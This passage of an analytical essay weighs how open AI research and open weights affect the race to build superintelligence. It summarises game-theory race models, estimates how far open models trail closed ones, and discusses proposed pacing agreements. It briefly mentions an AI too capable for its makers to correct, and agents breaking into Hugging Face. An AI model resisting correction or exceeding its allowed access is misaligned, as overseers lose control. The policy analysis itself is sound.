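This favours preparing for most cyberattacks and staging the release so that defenders get the model some months before everyone else. Early access should be broad, because if only large American companies get it, a small software maker or a foreign hospital will face the attacks without having had the chance to prepare.

The case for restricting open release is much stronger for biological weapons. Governments can also prepare for these by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, but much of this takes years, and open models trail the best closed models by months. If a model gives substantial help with such weapons when its safeguards are removed, its developer should therefore keep the weights private, even if it expects others to publish something similar within a year.

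## How does openness change a race to build superintelligence?

Openness could also help a developer that means no harm but is less careful than its competitors. In 2015, soon after OpenAI announced that it would make its work available to everyone, Scott Alexander told a story about such a developer in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander imagined a race to build superintelligence between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test his until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join him. But if Dr. Good works out how to build superintelligence, publishes the plans,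 and waits to build it until the safety work is done, Dr. Amoral can run the plans on his own supercomputer and win. Alexander argued that open research therefore lets the most careless person in the world set the pace for everyone.

Alexander defended two assumptions behind the story. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest ability to superintelligence very quickly. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach humans with nuclear weapons. The second is that AI is hard to control. When Google Maps routes a driver off a cliff, Google fixes the program, but a system more capable than its makers might stop them from fixing it. He thought OpenAI's approach would make much more sense if progress were slow and control easy, because the main question would then be who owned the systems.

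He also assumed that Dr. Amoral has a big enough computer and needs only the plans. Training is now so expensive that someone who has only read the paper is a long way from a working system. A closer match today would be a developer that published a finished model's weights before testing it.

In the post, Alexander asked why people who took the danger seriously had founded OpenAI. He feared that they were desperate because several Dr. Amorals were already moving fast and Dr. Good might need help from academics and open-source programmers to keep up. Sharing can therefore help the careful developer too, though the story does not show which of the two gains more.

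### How shared methods tighten the race

Bostrom described a more general mechanism that works even if no developer is especially careless. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. If they all share their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to put more developers near the frontier and leave smaller gaps between them late in the race.

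Suppose a laboratory's rate of progress is the quality of its methods multiplied by its computing power. Laboratory A has methods worth 3 and computing power of 2, so its rate is 6. Laboratory B has 1 of each, so its rate is 1. If A publishes its methods, B's rate rises to 3, and A's advantage falls from sixfold to twofold.

But sharing methods can also widen the gap between developers. Suppose a small laboratory has methods worth 3 and computing power of 1, while a large company has methods worth 1 and computing power of 4. Multiplying the two puts them almost level, at 3 and 4. After the laboratory publishes its methods, the company rises to 12 and the laboratory stays at 3. Bostrom's mechanism therefore works best when the developers with the best methods also have at least as much computing power as their rivals.

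A close race is dangerous because making an AI safe usually slows it down or delays its development. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept this for a while, but one that was barely ahead would lose its lead. The same is true of stopping to run tests.

Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of holding back, two developers would both hold back 81% of the time, but ten would all do so only 35% of the time.

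### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already put much of this reasoning into a mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

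The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is their enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, so μ measures how much capability can matter compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the most capable team could lead by twice as much as a rival could gain by dropping every precaution. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equal in capability and precautions decide the race. Adding the same amount to every team's capability doesn't change who wins, because only the differences between teams matter.

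Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same level of precautions, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. But its AI is now riskier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, they take full precautions.

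**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams still get higher scores, so a team wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against loss as before gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they would rarely win even if they were careful.

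When information is public, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses a level of precautions s, the second team can catch up only by lowering its own to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to challenge it. The leader can therefore take full precautions (s = 1) only if its lead is at least e.

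The overall chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s across all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Condition | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ < en | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Nothing | μ ≥ en | 0 |
| Their own capability | μ < en − e + 1 | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Their own capability | μ ≥ en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |
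| Everyone's capability | μ ≥ e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 2. With no information, each team chooses s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each chooses s = x/2. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's precautions average 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public information, the leader can take full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and the risk is 42%.

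Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nothing. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the model's other parameters, and the difference can be large when capability matters a great deal. With two bitter rivals and a high weight on capability (μ = 10), the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public information. With private information, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is very unlikely. With public information, two strong teams will also cut corners if they see they are nearly level.

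### Adding openness to the model

The model has no variable for openness, but its parameters can represent some of the effects Bostrom described. If published methods let more developers compete, n goes up. If published methods make developers more alike, μ goes down. Sharing might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust between teams. A team also loses less by coming second if the winner will share what it has built.

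| Situation | n | μ | e | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little sharing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 42% |
| More teams | 5 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Smaller differences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| More teams and smaller differences | 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| The same, with half the enmity | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 67% |

In this example, more teams and smaller differences each double the risk in the private case. Together they raise it from 33% to 83%. Halving enmity then lowers it only to 72%. To return the risk to 33%, enmity would have to fall to about 0.06, meaning the teams would hardly care who won.

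Representing openness this way is an interpretation, and none of the percentages is a forecast. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, and the example assumes fairly large changes in n and μ. A small increase in openness might barely change either. With other numbers, adding teams can lower the risk. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

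All the teams in the model understand the danger and value safety equally, but they still cut corners on safety when the race is close, so Bostrom's worry applies even without a Dr. Amoral.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed this assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* and found that information had a different effect.

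They consider two countries racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each country's performance, k, is again its capability minus its precautions. The first country wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each country has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, small differences in performance matter more, and when m is infinite the better performer always wins, as in the Armstrong model.

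Suppose the two countries are level and one of them lowers its precautions by 0.1. If m is 20, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%, which is very tempting. If m is 2, the chance rises only to 55%, and the country may well decide that the gain is not worth a greater risk of disaster. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

Publishing capabilities gives countries less reason to cut corners if they turn out to be far apart, because the one behind can see that it would probably lose anyway, but more reason if they turn out to be close. The second effect can be stronger in a very decisive race, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, the first is stronger, and disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at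 a decisiveness of m = 6. Knowing nobody's capabilities, even one's own, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but a serious developer is unlikely to be in that position.

The paper's historical examples illustrate the two effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme in response. These examples were chosen to fit the model, and building missiles quickly is not quite the same as skimping on safety.

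Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the race became more intense. Superintelligence could follow a similar pattern, in which case publishing capabilities might reduce risk early on and increase it near the end.

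Publishing detailed methods could also make the race more decisive, because a race is more decisive when everyone knows what has to be done and the main question is who does it fastest. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model this effect, but it suggests that openness about science could make openness about capabilities more dangerous.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since several developers may run risky tests before anyone wins. Each developer then bears the burden of its own precautions, while its rival gets part of the benefit. With maximum enmity and no information, if the loser's choices affect safety as much as the winner's, countries take only half as many precautions as they would if only the winner's choices mattered, unless they would have taken full precautions anyway. Openly sharing methods may allow many more developers to run such tests.

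### Holding back if a rival does

In these models each developer chooses its precautions once, so it cannot slow down when a rival does, as real developers can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

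Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model the problem. In their model, two companies improve their technology until they decide to stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. The more advanced the technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from the technology they have.

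If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends before the technology passes a certain level. At that level, a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because a bigger lead is no longer worth the danger. Knowing this, either company can safely stop first. But if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first may fall far behind before the other responds. Equilibria then exist in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

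More transparency does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once, but faster news can make this unstable, because each loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. Stopping becomes stable again only when news is faster still.

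In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which the companies can improve their AI. There is no danger as long as neither company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The companies can therefore either race or pace themselves, which means advancing together at speed g.

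The companies' choices depend on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single hazard rate.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep pacing, because either would do better by racing whatever the other did.
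- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which favours pacing.

Companies often keep new models private for some time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a company has built. During the delay, a company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the delay. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the rival is three months of full-speed work behind when it discovers the deception. Whether pacing can survive therefore depends on both the delay and the danger of racing. If racing is not very dangerous, pacing fails however short the delay is. If the danger is moderate,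 pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In this version of the model, racing is always possible too.

The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In their race, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, the same information can also reassure a company that its rival is keeping to a safe pace. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipated this when they noted that secrecy could interfere with building trust. Capability information is therefore more useful if developers have some chance of restraining one another. A company can also reveal how capable its AI is without helping a rival build the same thing, which is not true of sharing source code or weights.

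### More developers and a shared catastrophe

Openness could affect safety by letting more companies compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the industry splits the same total resources among more firms, it spends more of them on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

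When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out will still suffer if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A firm that can convincingly commit to caution does better, because its rivals then slow down too.

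Gan also finds that more laboratories make the race riskier. In the model described earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with the original three, and 81% with four or five. Halving how much the prize depends on who arrives first lowers the three-laboratory figure to 49%, which fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that less decisive races are safer. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and fitted other parts of the model to it, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Gan is also less optimistic about caution by a single firm. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow to that pace.

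These results count against openness only if openness increases the number of serious competitors. Published methods probably increase it, because they save newcomers years of research. Dean Ball says that open weights discourage investment. If he is right, open weights could reduce the number of competitors at the frontier, because some companies may give up trying to build the next model.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger would not make everybody stop. Suppose two countries are each ready to launch an AI that has a 20% chance of ruining both. If one waits and the other launches, the country that waited faces the same 20% chance of ruin and has also lost the prize. Since the chance of ruin is the same either way, making ruin ten times worse would not change the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in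 which developers launch although they expect to lose by it.

This conflicts with the Fudenberg and Koh result that greater danger favours pacing. It also conflicts with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, where cooperation is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the benefit of being first. The models differ mainly in what each developer expects its rival to do. Tan treats the race as already under way and the rival's launch as more or less certain, so waiting does not reduce the danger. In the other models, holding back can lead a rival to hold back too. Tan's argument is strongest in the last weeks of a close race and weaker years earlier, when both sides still have time to establish that they will wait.

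Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage, or having the winner share the prize. Sharing the prize works much like lower enmity in the Armstrong model, because it makes losing less bad. A binding promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make a race less intense without anyone publishing code or weights. Openness about methods may also make losing less bad, but it helps whoever is behind compete.

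### What these models leave out

Most of these models treat the number of developers, their resources and what they know about one another as given, so they can represent openness only as a change in those inputs. There is at least one exception. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel in which developers choose how open to be during the race. This is more realistic, since a company that is behind has more to gain from sharing than one that is ahead.

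Real developers differ in how much they care about safety and how dangerous they think AI is, but these models also tend to treat them as identical in both. If ten companies estimate the danger and the most optimistic one goes ahead, it acts on the estimate most likely to be too low. Openness could make this problem worse by bringing in more companies, or better by letting them see the evidence behind one another's estimates. *Racing to Ruin* captures a little of the difference between developers by including an untrustworthy rival, which is the closest any of these models comes to Dr. Amoral.

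The Armstrong model also omits shared safety research. It assumes that complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If published safety methods halved that penalty, the effect would be mathematically the same as doubling μ. In the example with five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk would fall from 83% to 67%. So the harm from sharing ordinary AI research might be partly offset if developers also shared ways to reduce the safety penalty. We can't estimate from this example how much sharing would reduce it.

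The models' payoffs are narrow too. Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause for everyone outside the laboratories. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster matters to companies only because it ends their profits. None of the models includes Bostrom's political problem, so a safe superintelligence that serves a dictator counts as a success.

Finally, almost no one except the competitors acts in these models. They leave out independent researchers who find a flaw in published code, employees who refuse to continue, and legislators who act after learning how fast a company is moving. Kantrowitz thought openness was valuable mainly because it lets outsiders correct powerful people's mistakes. If he was right, the models omit one of the main ways openness could make a race safer.

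## Could the leader still afford to pause?

The race models reduce safety precautions to a single number. Bostrom had two particular precautions in mind and thought a close race could rule out both.

### Stopping, or settling for a weaker system

The leading developer might need to pause before finishing its AI, because some of the work of controlling it may have to wait until the rest of the system exists. The right method could depend on how that system works. Bostrom supposed that designing, building and testing these remaining controls would take six months. In a close race, a team that paused to do this might lose the lead to a less careful developer.

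The second is to accept a safer but weaker system, such as Bostrom's example of an AI that runs a hundred times slower. He thought this sacrifice might be needed only until someone found a control method that weakened the system less, or until the leader had negotiated a global agreement against launching unsafe AI.

A developer can therefore pause alone only if the delay is shorter than its lead. Similar arithmetic applies if it continues with a weaker system instead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and its precautions cut its rate of progress to a fraction f of its rival's. The rival catches up after L/(1 − f) months. A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops completely and twelve if it continues at half its rival's speed. If the leader's AI does all its research and the safe version is a hundred times slower, the lead lasts only about two days longer than if the leader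 had stopped.

### Six months against four to seven

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. In long simulated attacks on company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

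A leader seven months ahead could finish Bostrom's six-month pause and still be a month ahead, but one with a four-month lead would lose it two months before the safety work was done.

This is a rough guide. AISI tested only hacking, and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also compared released models, and developers may have better ones they keep private.

The lag also measures how long a follower takes to reach the leader's old position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. A follower can catch up by repeating what the leader did, partly by studying the leader's products. To overtake, it has to find something new, which may take longer. In Bostrom's example,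 the difficulty of overtaking gives the leader little protection, because the leader's AI is complete except for the controls. A rival only has to reach the same point and switch on its own version.

The leader's margin over other closed companies may also matter more than its margin over open-weight developers. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks after that. The margins of error overlap, but the scores suggest that the top closed companies were only weeks apart. Google might therefore have overtaken a leader that paused, even if Z.ai had not yet caught up.

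### Kimi K3 and other measurements

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

| Date of estimate | What Epoch AI compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
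| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The lags in Raschka's figures for general ability are shorter but have not narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no open model had improved on it.

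Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They count three such eras since 2022 and find that in each one, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era.

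Kimi K3's launch on 16 July led to the strongest claims that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 immediately beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

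K3 did less well on other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall and probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. K3 could be near the frontier in web design but far from it in hacking. The ability that matters most in a race to superintelligence is probably AI research, which none of these tests measures directly.

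thezvi also remarked that K3's lag was shorter in months than earlier ones, but that "the months are denser now". AISI's estimates of progress in hacking illustrate this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it thought every 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, a model four months ahead could handle tasks 1.4 times as long as its follower could, and at the later rate 1.8 times as long. Faster progress therefore makes a four-month lead worth more in ability, but the leader still has only four months to pause.

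### The models nobody else can use

These comparisons leave out the strongest models. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three of its unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on general capability. Mills had already reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

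Anthropic's real lead over open-weight developers is therefore probably longer than public releases suggest. Suppose Anthropic keeps each model private for three months and Moonshot publishes its own at once. A public lag of three months then means a real lead of six months. But Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before announcing it, so the difference is smaller than this example implies. OpenAI has an unreleased November model too, so counting private models does not clearly lengthen Anthropic's lead over its closest rival.

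Private models also make it harder for a leader to know how far ahead it is. A company that might be eight months ahead, or only one month, cannot safely plan a six-month pause. It could better estimate its lead if its rivals published their capabilities.

### Why followers stay close when leaders publish less

The leaders now guard their methods more carefully than they used to. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If openness were the main reason for close races, this growing secrecy should have left followers further behind, yet open-weight developers are still only months behind.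 Knowledge must be reaching them in other ways, or they must be producing it themselves.

Published research still helps followers, as it did with K3's design. But the leader can read it too, so it narrows the gap only when the leader already knew the findings or can't use them as effectively as followers can.

Released weights cannot explain how Moonshot keeps up with Anthropic, because Anthropic does not release any. But Moonshot's weights do help the developers behind it. A company with enough chips could download K3.1 Pro and begin about three months behind the public frontier. It might lack the skill to improve the model much, but it would not have to repeat the years of work needed to reach that point. Open weights may therefore affect how many developers are close behind the leader more than how close the nearest one is.

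In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's ability for much less than it cost to develop. It requires only a customer account, so it works even if the stronger model's developer publishes nothing. That developer can close accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but they may be hard to tell from those of ordinary heavy users. thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled" and judged that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first. That would make sense if distillation had helped, because a model's answers reflect its later training most directly. Amodei wants controls on distillation. A laboratory could also protect its best model by keeping it for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling it.

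Staff still take ideas with them when they change employers, as they did in 2016. A researcher who moves to a rival knows which experiments failed and which succeeded, much of which never appears in papers. This may be one reason the big American laboratories are closer in capability to one another than to their open-weight followers.

Theft of a model's weights could end a lead immediately, since the thief would have the finished model. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so it is a poor explanation for how close competitors have stayed to the leader so far. Theft matters more for a future pause, because a leader that stopped for six months would have to protect its weights the whole time.

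Followers also make discoveries independently, which is easier once a leader has shown that something is possible, because they know the effort is likely to succeed. Cloutier and colleagues describe rivals identifying a leader's main advance and reverse-engineering it from the product. Any company that sells a model, or even announces an impressive result, gives its rivals this kind of hint.

Access to chips works differently, because two developers cannot use the same chip at once. Bostrom expected computing power to matter more as methods spread, and export controls on advanced chips are meant to use this to keep Chinese developers behind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that such controls can have only a limited effect. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in training and scored 147.4 on Epoch's index. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about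 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times fewer. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. According to the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer.

Besides a single training run, laboratories need chips for experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. If such systems take over most of the research, a laboratory with ten times as many chips could run roughly ten times as many AI researchers. Chip controls could then do more to preserve a lead late in the race than they do now.

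Nobody has measured how much each of these channels contributes. The leaders' own openness probably explains little of why followers are so close behind, because the leaders share so little about their best models. But they could still lose their lead by sharing more. Followers seem to need months to work out what a leader has done, and they might need only weeks if the leader published its methods.

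### Agreeing to slow down together

A leader does not need a long lead if its rivals agree to pause too. Companies have also paused briefly on their own. OpenAI interrupted training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Mills reports that Anthropic delayed a training run to improve security. But few people in the industry think a company could sustain a long pause alone.

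On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

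The letter does not yet call for a slowdown, which helps explain its wide support. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, as did Dean Ball, who thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter greatly understated the danger. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

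Researchers had already proposed schemes of this kind. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is more specific about when to stop. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and its loss is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability.

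Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss figures in return. But he does not think loss is enough by itself. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for things like writing working code. A laboratory could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable while staying within a limit on loss.

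Limits of this kind would also use up the leader's advantage. If the leader reaches a limit first and waits there, its followers have time to catch up. They would then all start towards the next limit almost level, and a laboratory that had kept its promise would have little protection if another broke its own. The limits could substitute for a lead only if the laboratories could check that everyone was observing them.

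### Public weights and a pacing agreement

Checking requires openness about capabilities and conduct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. But the best evidence about a laboratory's pace may also help its rivals, as METR's redacted assessment illustrates. Letting inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions would partly solve this problem. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations.

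Public weights make an agreement harder in other ways. A group, like a single developer, can pause only for as long as its lead over the best developer outside it. Suppose the leading closed laboratories all stop, and the best outsider is four months behind them. After six months the outsider could be two months ahead. If the outsider joined the agreement, the group could pause for as long as its lead over the next developer. But if the outsider had already published its weights, that next developer could use them to catch up much faster. Bostrom also expected a larger pool of competitors to find it harder to coordinate.

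Enforcement would be difficult too. Anyone with the weights of a model near the limit could keep training it privately, using much less computing power than it would take to train one from scratch. Inspectors might notice a new data centre, but could easily miss a few months of extra training in an existing one. And if a published model turned out to be over the limit, nobody could withdraw it.

Open weights do help an agreement in one way, by letting outsiders test a model directly. AISI could therefore measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed without relying on Z.ai's figures. If Chinese developers kept their best models private, American laboratories would know less about how close those developers were, and might refuse to pause for fear that the gap was small. Testing through a developer's service would provide some of the same information, but only for as long as the developer allowed it.

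An effective agreement would therefore probably have to restrict both training and the release of weights near or above each limit. The restriction on releases would affect Anthropic little, because it does not publish its weights. Moonshot and Z.ai would give up one of their main ways of competing, and would presumably want something in return. OpenAI would face a smaller conflict of the same kind, since it signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights four days before the pacing letter appeared.

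## Does openness prevent a small group from taking control?

An agreement that kept the most capable weights private would leave them with a few companies and the governments that supervise those companies. Some supporters of openness think this is more dangerous than a close race. They argue that if everyone has advanced AI, no company, government or faction can use it to rule everyone else.

### The case for giving everyone the technology

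When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In the interview, which Bostrom quotes, he said this would prevent any small group from having powers that everyone else lacked.

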